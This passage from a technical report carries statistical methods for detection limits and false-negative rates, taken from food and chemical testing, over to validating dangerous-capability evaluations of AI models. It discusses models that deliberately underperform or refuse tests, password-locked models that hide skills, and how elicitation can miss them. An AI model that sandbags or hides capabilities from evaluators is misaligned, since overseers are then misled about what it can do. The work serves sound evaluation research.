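The relative level of detection (RLOD) avoids this dependence. It is the new method's LOD divided by the reference method's, so a value of 2 means that the new method needs twice as much contamination to reach the same POD. Under the single-hit model, the analyst can calculate it without knowing how many cells the portions contained:

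RLOD = ln(1 − POD of the reference method) / ln(1 − POD of the new method)

The unknown level appears in both logarithms, so it cancels in their ratio. For the invented results, the RLOD is ln 0.4 / ln 0.6, or about 1.8. The RLOD is the FDA's preferred statistic for comparing methods.

ISO 16140-2, the international standard for validating new microbiological methods against a reference method, compares the observed RLOD with a preset acceptability limit, usually cited as 1.5 for a paired study and 2.5 for an unpaired one. In a paired study, both methods start from the same enriched portion, so either both have cells to detect or neither does. In an unpaired study, each method has its own portions, so chance alone can make their results differ more. The invented study above was unpaired, so the new method would pass with an RLOD of 1.8, though it would have failed the paired limit.

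An assessor should take the limits and formulas from the current text of the standard. ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2024), an amendment to the standard, revised the RLOD calculations for studies involving several laboratories. In June 2026, NMKL updated its own protocol to match, "except for the recognised errors in the amendment". NMKL provides calculations for paired studies only when several laboratories take part. A separate amendment, to ISO 16140-4, also uses a limit of 2.5, which it applies to a laboratory that tests larger portions than those in the original validation (ISO, 2024).

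The limits are a judgement about how much worse a new method may be. Food Quality & Safety reports that ISO used earlier validation studies and expert opinion to set the acceptability limits for another part of the standard, which counts disagreements between the two methods. Those limits replaced a chi-squared test of statistical significance, which had missed differences that many microbiologists considered important. The magazine does not explain how ISO chose the RLOD limits.

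A method can pass a limit of 2.5 even if its true RLOD is higher. Suppose that each method tests 20 portions of its own at a level where the reference method is positive half the time. A new method that is as good as the reference will exceed the limit by chance in about 3% of studies, and a method whose true RLOD is 2.5 will pass about half the time. The limit therefore protects the developer of a good method better than it protects consumers, unless the assessor applies it to the upper end of the confidence interval.

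### Variation between laboratories

A curve measured in one laboratory reflects that laboratory's staff, equipment and materials. Another laboratory may follow the same written method and miss contamination that the first would have found. To measure this variation, Uhlig and Gowik give each laboratory its own λ and estimate how widely the values vary.

In the worked example, five laboratories test a culture method on samples with a nominal 0.8 colony-forming units (CFU, roughly the number of living cells) per millilitre. Each laboratory runs the test under eight combinations of technician, culture medium, thawing process, incubator and background bacteria, with four replicates of each. The five factors have 32 possible combinations, but a balanced selection of eight is enough to estimate each factor's effect.

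The laboratories find the target in 59%, 69%, 25%, 28% and 34% of their samples. Taken separately, these shares imply LOD50s from about 0.5 to 1.9 CFU per millilitre. The lowest LOD50 implies a λ above 1, which is impossible if the samples contain their nominal concentration. Uhlig and Gowik keep such values because they can be a sign that the true contamination is higher than the nominal figure, or that the method gives too many false positives.

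The average LOD50 is 1.13 CFU per millilitre, but it varies widely. The natural logarithm of λ has a standard deviation of 0.76 across laboratories and working conditions, so 95% of LOD50s should lie between about 0.25 and 5.0, a twentyfold range. The average LOD95 is 4.9 CFU per millilitre, but a laboratory at the upper end of the range would need about 22 to detect the target 95% of the time. An assessor who knew only the average would greatly overestimate that laboratory's ability to detect the target. Uhlig and Gowik consider the spread large enough to question whether the method is fit for use, although uneven samples may account for some of it.

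To allow for uneven samples, they also calculate the RLOD for every laboratory and setting, using a reference method with an LOD50 of 0.88. The overall RLOD is 1.28. A fall in the standard deviation would suggest that uneven samples caused some of the variation. They report a fall from 0.76 to 0.49, but they calculated 0.76 from natural logarithms and 0.49 from logarithms to base 10. On the natural scale, 0.49 becomes 1.13, so the standard deviation rises. Part of that rise is probably due to chance, because each RLOD rests on only four replicates per method. Either way, the example does not show that uneven samples caused the variation.

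ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) extends this approach to chemical tests. It requires at least eight laboratories, four levels, and eight replicates per level in each laboratory. It recommends five levels and 12 replicates for more reliable estimates. At least two levels should give between 20% and 80% positive results across the laboratories.

The single-hit formula does not suit most chemical tests. A portion of food at the detection limit may contain one bacterium, but it contains an enormous number of molecules of a drug residue, so the luck of sampling hardly matters. The curve rises because of measurement noise, and its steepness varies from test to test. ISO therefore fits a more flexible S-shaped curve:

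POD = ceiling − (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (x / aC)^B)

Here x is the concentration, B sets the steepness, C is the midpoint for an average laboratory, and a adjusts that midpoint for an individual laboratory. The floor is the false-positive rate. The ceiling is the highest POD the test reaches. If the ceiling is only 90%, the test has no LOD95, because it misses at least one positive sample in ten at every concentration. A capability test could have such a ceiling if some models deliberately underperformed, since a more capable model would not necessarily be easier to detect.

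ISO illustrates the method with a test for gluten in corn products, which had to detect contamination below a threshold of 20 mg/kg. Each of 18 laboratories ran ten tests at four concentrations:

| Gluten, mg/kg | Positive results in all laboratories |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2 of 180 |
| 2.42 | 177 of 180 |
| 5.48 | 178 of 180 |
| 9.38 | 180 of 180 |

No tested level had a POD between 20% and 80%, so the study does not meet ISO's recommendation. The midpoint of the curve lies somewhere between 0.88 and 2.42 mg/kg, but the data give little information about its exact position or the curve's steepness there. This hardly matters for the test's purpose, because all 180 results, from 18 laboratories, were positive at less than half the threshold. The LOD50 is a good measure for comparing methods, but an assessor deciding whether a test is good enough needs the POD at the level of concern.

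One laboratory missed two of its ten samples at 5.48 mg/kg and one at 2.42 mg/kg, which makes three of the study's five misses above the lowest level. The pooled figure of 178 out of 180 does not show this. The same could happen with a capability test if one team were worse than others at elicitation, and an assessor would need results from more than one team to notice.

### Two error rates in chemistry

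Chemists often classify a substance as "detected" or "not detected" by comparing an instrument's reading with a cut-off. The chemist Lloyd Currie showed in 1968 that this involves two separate decisions, each with its own error rate.

Readings from blank samples vary around their average. The laboratory reports "detected" when a reading is above a critical value, which it sets so that only a small share of blanks exceed it. If blank readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a critical value 1.645σ above their average gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

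If a sample's true concentration is exactly at the critical value, half its readings fall below that value, so the test misses it 50% of the time. To bring the false-negative rate down to 5%, the true concentration has to be another 1.645σ higher. Currie's detection limit is therefore 3.29σ above the blank, assuming that σ is the same at both concentrations. If σ were 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, for example, the laboratory would report "detected" for readings above 0.82, but could promise to detect a residue 95% of the time only if its true concentration were at least 1.65.

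On the POD curve, the critical value is the LOD50 and the detection limit is the LOD95. The LOD95 is twice the LOD50 here, compared with 4.3 times for bacteria under the single-hit model, so an assessor cannot use the conversion factor from one kind of test for another.

The terminology makes it easy to confuse the two quantities. The FDA's glossary defines "detection limit" as the lowest amount statistically different from a blank, without specifying how often the test would miss that amount. Its "minimum detectable concentration" does limit misses, because the reading must have a high probability, usually above 95%, of exceeding the cut-off. ISO's *Capability of detection* (2021) uses "minimum detectable value" for what IUPAC, the international chemists' union, calls the detection limit. For yes-or-no tests, ISO prefers "level of detection" and adds the required POD to the name, as in LOD95.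 An assessor who sees only "detection limit" in a report should ask for the rates of both false alarms and misses. The EU's 5% rule for residue screening, for example, limits the rate of misses.

If a developer sets the pass mark for a capability test just above the scores of models it already considers safe, it has made only the first of Currie's decisions. The mark controls how often a safe model triggers a false alarm, but a model exactly at the level of concern might still score below it half the time or more.

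## Estimating the false-negative rate from samples known to be positive

To estimate a test's false-negative rate, a laboratory runs the test on known positives and divides the number of misses by the number of positives. *Bewertung der Leistung und Unsicherheit in der qualitativen chemischen Analyse* (2021), the German edition of the Eurachem/CITAC guide to qualitative chemical analysis, gives the example of a method that detects 228 of 233 positives. It misses 5, so its estimated false-negative rate is 5 / 233, or 2.1%. An assessor then has to work out which future samples this rate applies to and how much of it is due to chance.

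### Which positives the rate describes

A false-negative rate should be reported with the contamination level it applies to, because a laboratory could otherwise report very different rates for the same method. The Salmonella method with a λ of 0.5 misses a third of contaminated portions at its LOD50, but fewer than 1% at an average of ten cells per portion.

A false-negative rate should also be reported with the population of samples it describes. Eurachem/CITAC notes that a laboratory may need separate tables of results for different levels and matrices. Suppose that 200 of the 233 positives were heavily contaminated, 33 were near the level of concern, and all five misses were among the 33 (an invented split). The method would then miss 15% of the samples that matter most, even though its pooled false-negative rate was 2.1%.

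How a laboratory establishes its positives also affects the estimated false-negative rate. It may know a sample is positive because of where it came from, such as a patient with a firm diagnosis, or because the laboratory added the target itself. Or it may count a sample as positive when a confirmatory method and another method both find the target. This last definition is sometimes the only practical one, because some materials are too complex to imitate. But it excludes every positive that either method missed, so the remaining samples tend to be easier to detect.

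Published error rates can be too low for a similar reason. If the original study used clean materials with far more of the target than the cut-off, a laboratory with dirtier samples nearer the cut-off should expect more misses.

### Inclusivity panels

A test can detect every common strain of a bacterium and still miss unusual ones, so the FDA requires the developer of a new method to try it on an inclusivity panel, a collection of different strains of the target. The panel has 50 strains for most bacteria and 100 serotypes for Salmonella. (Serotypes are varieties that laboratories distinguish by the molecules on the cell surface.) The developer chooses strains for their genetic, serological or biochemical diversity, and also considers how dangerous, common and available they are. To check for false positives, the developer uses a second panel of 30 related but harmless or irrelevant strains.

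A panel of 50 strains will usually reveal a large blind spot. If a test missed 5% of strains, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one that it misses. If the test missed only 1%, the chance would be 39% with 50 strains and 63% with 100. Deliberately choosing unusual strains should improve these odds.

The same deliberate choice means the panel cannot give a false-negative rate for food. If a test missed two serotypes out of 100, and those two caused a fifth of all contamination, it would miss at least a fifth of contaminated food, not 2%.

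The developer also tests the panel under easy conditions, in pure culture without food, at 10 to 100 times the method's LOD50. A miss at these levels is unlikely to be due to chance, so it suggests that the test does not detect that strain. But a strain that the test detects poorly can still pass. Under the single-hit model, if the test is ten times less sensitive to one strain than to the others, it has a 50% chance of detecting that strain at the bottom of the permitted range and a 99.9% chance at the top.

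For a capability test, the equivalent of a panel would be a set of capable models that differ in how they were built and how they do the task. Twelve fine-tuned copies of one model would be more like twelve cultures of a single strain.

### The limit when a test misses nothing

Suppose a test detects all n of n known positives. Its observed false-negative rate is zero, but a test that sometimes misses could have had a lucky run. If the true false-negative rate is q, the chance of detecting one positive is 1 − q, and the chance of detecting all n is (1 − q)^n. The higher q is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

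(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Known positives, all detected | 95% upper limit on the false-negative rate | Chance that a test missing 10% would get the same perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 12 | 22% | 28% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | practically zero |

For n above about 20, the limit is close to 3/n. The first row applies to the five high-level portions in the FDA's single-laboratory study. A method that misses almost half of such portions could still detect all five. Fearn (2006), a statistician, told a seminar on method validation that one binary result carries very little information.

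The 95% refers to the procedure. If a test's true rate is above the limit a laboratory intends to claim, the laboratory has less than a 5% chance of getting the perfect score it needs to make the claim. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the laboratory knew about the test beforehand.

When the test misses any known positives, the formula needs extra terms for the chances of one miss, two misses and so on. The hypothetical network intrusion suite described earlier flagged 11 of 12 known positives, so its observed false-negative rate is 8%, but the 95% upper limit is 34%. On this evidence alone, the developer could set P no higher than 66% in the assessor's wording, and only for models like those 12.

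Laboratories often use approximate formulas, which can be too generous in small studies. Eurachem/CITAC uses the Wilson interval and reports that five detections out of five give a two-sided interval for sensitivity of 57% to 100%. To compare sensitivity with a minimum requirement, the guide recommends a one-sided version, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.64. The lower limit then rises to 65%, which implies a false-negative rate of at most 35%. But a test that misses 35% of positives would still detect five out of five 12% of the time, so the real confidence is 88% rather than 95%. The exact 95% upper limit on the false-negative rate is 45%. If all of 59 positives are detected, the Wilson and exact limits nearly agree, at 4.4% and 5.0%.

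All these limits assume that each positive is a separate draw from the population of interest. Testing 59 portions of one spiked cheese provides good evidence about that cheese but little about others, so Eurachem/CITAC calls for the 59 tests to cover the likely range of materials. Similarly, running a capability test 59 times on one capable model would show how consistently the test flags that model, but it would still provide only one known positive.

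### How many known positives to plan for

Eurachem/CITAC gets the numbers in the table by the reverse calculation, working out how many samples a laboratory must test to be 95% sure of seeing at least one error. The laboratory needs 59 samples if the error rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 598 if it is 0.5%. For 99% confidence, the numbers rise to 90, 459 and 919.

These are minimum numbers for checking that a rate is acceptable. To estimate the rate even roughly, a laboratory usually needs five to ten times as many. A Eurachem workshop report similarly warns that reliably quantifying a 1% false-positive rate takes at least 1,500 tests on negative cases, and the arithmetic is the same for false negatives and positive cases. With 299 tests and a true rate of 1%, a laboratory would expect three errors, which give a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 1,500 tests it would expect 15,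 which narrows the interval to between 0.6% and 1.6%.

An assessor of a rule-out claim usually needs only the upper limit, so the smaller numbers are the relevant ones. But a plan that allows no misses will often reject a good test. A test with a true false-negative rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of detecting 59 positives out of 59. Allowing a few misses makes the plan fairer, at the cost of more positives:

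| Misses allowed | Known positives needed to show a rate of at most 5% | Chance that a test with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts. If it planned for 59 samples but allowed itself to continue to 93 after one miss, the probability of accepting a test with a true false-negative rate of 5% would rise from about 5% to 7.5%.

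AOAC International's *Presidential Task Force on Best Practices for Microbiological Methodology* (2006) recommended this kind of planning, in which laboratories decide what level of poor performance a study must detect, and with what probability, and then calculate the number of samples. The usual practice was to accept studies because they had a standard number of laboratories, materials and replicates. The FDA's guidelines still specify standard numbers, but leave the acceptable error rates to be settled with the agency's validation subcommittee. In the FDA's multi-laboratory study, ten laboratories each test eight portions per level. If all 80 high-level portions were positive, the upper limit on the false-negative rate would be 3.7%, provided that the laboratories performed alike.

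When a laboratory will use a cheap test widely, Eurachem/CITAC allows the laboratory to start by showing that the error rate is below, say, 5%, and to refine the figure with experience. When tests are expensive or samples are few, it recommends running every test alongside a confirmatory one and recalculating the error rates from time to time. Capability tests are closer to the second case, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and may never have 59 known positives for a single capability.

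### Accepting a test for a new food

Under FDA rules, a laboratory can extend a validated method to a new food in a familiar category on little evidence. Once its spiked portions have given at least seven positives and no negatives, or 19 positives out of 20, the FDA considers the method verified for that food and the laboratory can stop spiking.

By the exact formula, a test that detects seven out of seven positive samples could still have a false-negative rate of up to 35%, and one that detects 19 out of 20 could have a rate of up to 22%. The FDA describes 19 out of 20 as "a >95% confidence level", but 95% is the share of portions detected. The confidence that the method detects at least 95% of such portions is only 26%.

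A method that missed 10% of spiked portions would have a 48% chance of passing on the first seven. If the laboratory continued to 20 portions after a single miss, the method's overall chance of passing would be 57%.

The rule is easier to defend as a check for severe interference. The method has already passed a fuller validation on related foods, and the remaining worry is that something in the new food suppresses the bacteria or the test. If an ingredient caused the method to miss half the spiked portions, all seven would test positive less than 1% of the time, so the rule would usually detect the problem. But it could easily fail to detect an ingredient that caused the method to miss 10% of them.

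A developer applying a validated capability test to a new type of model could use the rule for the same limited purpose. Seven detections would be some evidence that the test still worked, but too few to claim the false-negative rate from the original validation.

### Calculating the rate from a model of the signal

A laboratory without hundreds of positives can sometimes calculate its error rates from the way its instrument's readings vary. Eurachem/CITAC offers this as an alternative for highly selective methods, whose errors are too rare to count. It has several requirements:

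- The classification has to depend on a measured number. If an analyst judges a colour change by eye, the laboratory has no choice but to count errors.
- The assumed distribution has to fit the readings, especially in the tails where errors occur. If the readings do not follow a normal distribution, assuming that they do may understate the error rate. The laboratory can instead simulate readings from a more realistic distribution and count how often they fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.
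- The averages, standard deviations and other inputs have to come from good data.

The guide's short example shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. A laboratory identifies deltamethrin, a pesticide, in olive oil by its retention time, the time it takes to pass through the instrument. Retention times have a standard deviation of 0.022 minutes, and the laboratory accepts a peak within 0.045 minutes of the time it measured for a pure standard that day. If the standard's time were exact, the laboratory would reject 5% of genuine deltamethrin peaks. But it measures the standard only once a day, so that reading varies too. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.022, or 0.031 minutes, which raises the false-negative rate to about 16%. *Evaluation of the uncertainty of qualitative analysis* (Bettencourt da Silva, 2024) allows for the variation in both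 readings in an example on benzene in air.

The guide's false-positive figure in the same example is further off. It gives a 1.5% chance that the laboratory would accept another substance that comes through 0.05 minutes earlier than deltamethrin. The correct figure is about 41%, because the acceptance window opens only 0.005 minutes after the substance's average time. The 1.5% is the chance that the substance's reading comes later than deltamethrin's own time.

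Bettencourt da Silva sets the cut-off for identifying a plastic at the fifth percentile of the match scores of particles known to be that plastic, so that the method detects 95% of them. Many capability tests also produce scores, so a tester could set a cut-off in the same way. Suppose that 12 known-positive models have an average score of 60 on a capability test, with a standard deviation of 10 (invented figures). If scores were normally distributed and these were the exact values for all such models, a cut-off of about 44 would miss 5% of them. Because the values are estimated from only 12 models, the tester would need a lower cut-off to be 95% confident of missing no more than 5%. Using standard statistical tables, it would be 2.74 standard deviations below the average, at about 33. Without assuming a normal distribution, the tester would need 59 known positives for the same confidence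 and would have to set the cut-off at the lowest score among them.

The assumption therefore substitutes for data from 47 models. It would fail if some capable models refused the tasks or deliberately underperformed, because their scores could fall far below what a bell curve fitted to cooperative models would predict. The lower cut-off also produces more false positives.

Eurachem/CITAC suggests logistic regression when the chance of detection depends strongly on the level x. The laboratory fits a curve of the form

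ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

where p is the chance of a positive result. Each sample can have a different level, and the laboratory need test it only once. This would suit a collection of models with varying degrees of a capability, but someone would first have to measure each model's level independently of the test.

### When the reference method is wrong

Laboratories often identify positives with a reference method, which can itself miss some. FSIS's *Validation Studies Pathogen Detection Methods*, guidance from the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, calls two tests equivalent when their performance is statistically indistinguishable under the intended conditions of use. If the reference method misses 20% of positives, an equivalent test would also miss about 20%.

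The effect on the measured false-negative rate depends on whether the two methods miss the same samples. Suppose that 200 samples are contaminated, the reference method misses 40 of them and the new method misses 20, so its true false-negative rate is 10%. The laboratory sees only the 160 samples that the reference method found:

| Overlap between the two methods' misses | New method's misses among the 160 | Apparent false-negative rate |
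|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12.5% |
| What chance alone would produce | 16 | 10% |
| Complete | 0 | 0% |

A method that misses one positive in ten will appear to miss none if the method used to identify the known positives misses the same ones. Two methods that share a step are likely to miss some of the same positives. For example, if both start with the same enrichment broth, neither will find cells that cannot grow in it.

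False positives from the reference method distort the rate in the other direction, making it look too high. If the reference also reported eight clean samples as contaminated, and the new method correctly reported them as negative, the middle row would become 24 misses out of 168, or 14%. A new method that is better than the reference also looks worse than it is, because its additional detections look like false positives unless the laboratory confirms them by other means.

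A developer might validate a quick automated suite against a longer evaluation by experts. If both used the same weak elicitation, or the model refused or underperformed in both, they would miss many of the same capabilities, and the suite's false-negative rate would appear much lower than it was. The known positives need to come from evidence that does not share the suite's weaknesses.

To estimate a test's chance of detecting each bacterium, a laboratory needs to count the bacteria in some other way, even if it tests several dilutions. *Validation of qualitative microbiological test methods*, by IJzerman-Boon and van den Heuvel, shows that without such a count the laboratory can estimate only the product of the bacteria's density and the chance of detecting each one. In the single-hit model this product is λx, so a method that detects every cell at an average of one per portion gives the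 same results as a method that detects half the cells at an average of two.

### Paired and unpaired portions

In a paired study, the methods share each portion, so a confirmed positive from one exposes a miss by the other. Suppose that 60 portions give these results:

| | New method positive | New method negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method positive | 28 | 7 |
| Reference method negative | 3 | 22 |

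If we treat the reference method as correct, the new method missed 7 of 35 positives, or 20%. If the laboratory confirms the new method's three extra detections, there are 38 known positives, of which the new method missed 7 (18%) and the reference method missed 3 (8%). Some of the 22 samples negative on both methods may also be contaminated. If the two methods' misses were independent, the expected number of contaminated samples among those 22 would be 7 × 3 / 28, or 0.75.

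For paired results, AOAC International recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the portions on which the methods disagree. Here those portions split seven to three. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

Food Quality & Safety points out that an unpaired study has no direct link between the two methods' results. At low contamination many portions contain no cells, so the new method may correctly give a negative on one portion while the reference method correctly gives a positive on another. Complaints about the high rate of apparent false negatives in unpaired studies helped lead AOAC International to set up its task force. The task force urged strong caution about the term "false negative" and recommended correcting sensitivity estimates for the number of portions expected to contain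 no cells under a Poisson distribution.

The task force's report gives no worked figures, but the correction is simple. At an average of x cells per portion, a share 1 − e^(−x) of portions contains at least one cell. The false-negative rate among those portions is therefore

1 − POD / (1 − e^(−x))

Suppose that a laboratory spikes 60 portions with an average of one cell each and the method finds 30 positive. Only 63% of the portions, about 38, should contain a cell, so the estimated false-negative rate is 1 − 0.50 / 0.63, or 21%. Assuming that every portion contains a cell would give 50%.

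The correction removes a bias, but the estimate is still rough. Chance variation in the 30 positives alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 42%. The estimate also depends on the cell count, and would be 9% if the true average were 0.8 cells and 30% if it were 1.25. If the cells clumped, more portions would be empty than the formula assumes, and the laboratory would wrongly count the extra negatives as false negatives.

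When portions average five cells, fewer than 1% are empty and the correction hardly matters. A laboratory that wants to estimate a false-negative rate should therefore test at the level of concern if nearly every portion at that level would contain the target.

A developer can pair capability tests by running the suite and the reference evaluation on the same version of a model, with the same tools and safeguards. If the suite is run on a later version than the reference evaluation, a negative from the suite may be a miss, or the later version may have lost the capability. The Poisson correction cannot resolve that ambiguity, because there is no equivalent formula for how often a new version of a model lacks a capability the old one had.

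## Finding models known to have the capability

A laboratory validating a Salmonella test can assemble a panel of 100 serotypes that other scientists have already isolated and identified. A developer validating a capability test has no such collection, so it must find or build its own models known to have the capability. For each model, an assessor should ask what evidence other than the test itself shows that it has the capability, and how closely it resembles the models the test will be used on.

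*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to give such answers, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not supply the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French-English dictionary.

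A rule-out claim is about possession. A known positive is therefore a model that has exhibited the capability somewhere.

### Later, stronger models

The simplest known positive is a model that has already shown the dangerous capability. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, in the incident CSIS describes, would serve as known positives for a test of network intrusion. Astra, which turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks, would serve for a test of exploit development. Both examples came from a frontier developer's own training, so they should resemble the next model an assessor has to judge more closely than a model built specifically to be a known positive would.

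Outsiders can sometimes get access to such models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, but a similar arrangement could supply known positives from four developers. The companies could withdraw from the pilot silently until they had approved the release of their information. A validation study would need a stricter rule, because otherwise a company could withdraw a model that the test had missed.

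Validating a test on stronger models has two drawbacks. First, their capabilities may be so far above the level of concern that they are too easy to detect. A tester could cut a strong model's computing budget until it could only just complete separate tasks at the level of concern, but a strong model with little compute may not fail in the same way as a weaker model with plenty. Second, when a developer tests the first model that might cross a threshold, no stronger model exists to validate the test on.

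### Models trained to have the skill

A developer without a model that has the capability can try to make one by fine-tuning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses models made this way to validate a measurement of a different property, whose approval a model is trying to win. Nobody knows the right answer for a new model, so the researchers first trained models to please one known authority each. If the measurement identified the same authority for all of these models, it would be faulty.

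A record of training a model to have a capability is not enough to show that the model has it, because training can fail. The developer also needs to see the model succeed on tasks that were kept out of both the training and the test.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behavior. A model organism must show the behavior reliably and remain about as capable in general as the model it came from. Some of the earlier studies the paper compares reported only how often the behavior appeared. An assessor should also ask for evidence of general ability, because a model damaged by narrow training is a poor stand-in for a frontier model.

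Even a well-made model may be too easy to detect. Weeks of training on intrusion exercises could produce a model that readily attempts every exercise, whereas a model that picked up the skill in general training might refuse or need careful prompting. Food laboratories refrigerate spiked portions for days so that the added cells behave more like real contamination, but capability testers have no comparable standard procedure. For weapons, a successful known positive would also be dangerous in itself, so the developer may have to settle for a harmless stand-in skill.

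### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. Because the password contains no information about how to do the task, good performance with it shows that the model has the skill, so the tester doesn't need a separate reference method. The tester then tries to elicit the skill without the password and compares the two results.

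How much fine-tuning recovered depended on the task and on the training material:

- For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.
- Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each example contains less information.
- When the models had to explain mistakes in code, training on good demonstrations never brought them up to their performance with the password.
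- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left performance far below the password level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without demonstrating any, recovered most of the performance in coding. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

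*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which training recovered full performance in every underperforming model. The exercise included too few models to estimate a detection rate.

These recovery rates may be too optimistic for real models. A naturally hidden skill could depend on context in more complicated ways than one locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. In a small experiment, toy models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

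A password-locked model is therefore more useful for rejecting an elicitation method than for approving one. A method that cannot recover a skill hidden behind a simple password should not support a claim that a model lacks a capability, but one that succeeds might still miss a skill hidden in another way. The 2024 models are also a poor check on elicitation by prompting alone, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make them resist it.

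### Older models whose capability came to light after release

Sometimes a model fails a test, the developer releases it, and somebody later gets it to do the task. Such a model is a valuable known positive because nobody built it to be one. It may also be close to the level of concern if it can barely do the task with the best available tools.

Some older models probably have the capability without anyone having recognized it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks elicitation changed performance much more than moving from one model version to the next. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, cites a gap of about 30 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model. In its own experiments, the gap did not reliably shrink as models improved, and among Anthropic's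 models it grew on the harder tasks. A developer could rerun old models with current scaffolds to see which now succeed.

A later success does not always mean that the original test was wrong. If the original report limited its claim to a particular scaffold, success with a better one doesn't make the claim false, though it does show how narrow the claim was. To count the model as a known positive for the current test, the developer should show that it can succeed with the tools and budget that the test allows.

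The collection will also be biased towards capabilities that were easy enough for someone to find. A capability that nobody has elicited cannot be included, although a test is most likely to miss capabilities of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues could point to only a few natural failures of elicitation. In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Human experts

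A developer can also give the tasks to people whose work has already shown their skill. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

If experts cannot complete an exercise, it may be broken or much harder than the developer thought, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence of safety. An expert's success shows that the exercise is feasible and is scored correctly when completed. The time experts take also helps define L.

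Of all the candidates, experts least resemble the model under test. They do not depend on a scaffold, and no one has trained them to refuse. If a suite flagged all 12 experts, the developer would have good evidence about the exercises but none about elicitation. The developer should therefore exclude experts from the known positives used to calculate a false-negative rate for models.

### The time-horizon curve is not a POD curve

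For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a human expert. The result looks much like a POD curve. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5's, for example, was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

| | Time-horizon curve | POD curve for a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One model | One test |
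| Horizontal axis | Difficulty of the task, in expert time | Capability level of the model |
| Vertical axis | Chance that the model completes the task | Chance that the test flags the model |
| Each data point comes from | A task | A model |
| The 50% point | The model's 50% time horizon | The test's LOD50 |

A well-measured time-horizon curve does not mean that a test has a well-measured detection limit. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. These runs locate the model on the horizontal axis of a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, but they do not show how often some other test would flag it.

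The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A capability test that used tasks from the middle group would get a very different result from one that used tasks the model always failed.

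### A graded series of models

To plot a POD curve for the network intrusion suite, a developer would need a graded series of models, with several unrelated models at each of several known levels. Suppose that a model's level is its 50% time horizon on a separate set of intrusion tasks, and that the level of concern is four hours. With 40 models, the results might be as follows (invented figures):

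| Time horizon, hours | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 8 |
| 1 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 8 | 8 of 8 |

From the eight models at four hours alone, the lower 95% confidence limit on the POD is only 53%. A logistic curve fitted to all 40 models gives an estimated POD of 89% at four hours, with a lower limit of about 69%. The lower limit is higher because the fit assumes that the POD follows a logistic curve. The suite flags half the models at two hours, and its estimated LOD50 is 1.8 hours. Its estimated LOD95 is 5.5 hours, so it falls short of 95% detection at the four-hour level of concern.

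METR's data could be a starting point for the horizontal axis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks. But a time horizon measures level much less exactly than a count of bacteria does.

Errors in the human times could make the suite miss capable models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the horizons in the invented series were too low by that factor, models with a true horizon of four hours would be labeled 1.7 hours, and the suite would flag only about 47% of them. This would matter if the developer's "four hours" meant four hours of a real attacker's work, but not if the level of concern had been defined on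 the same faulty scale.

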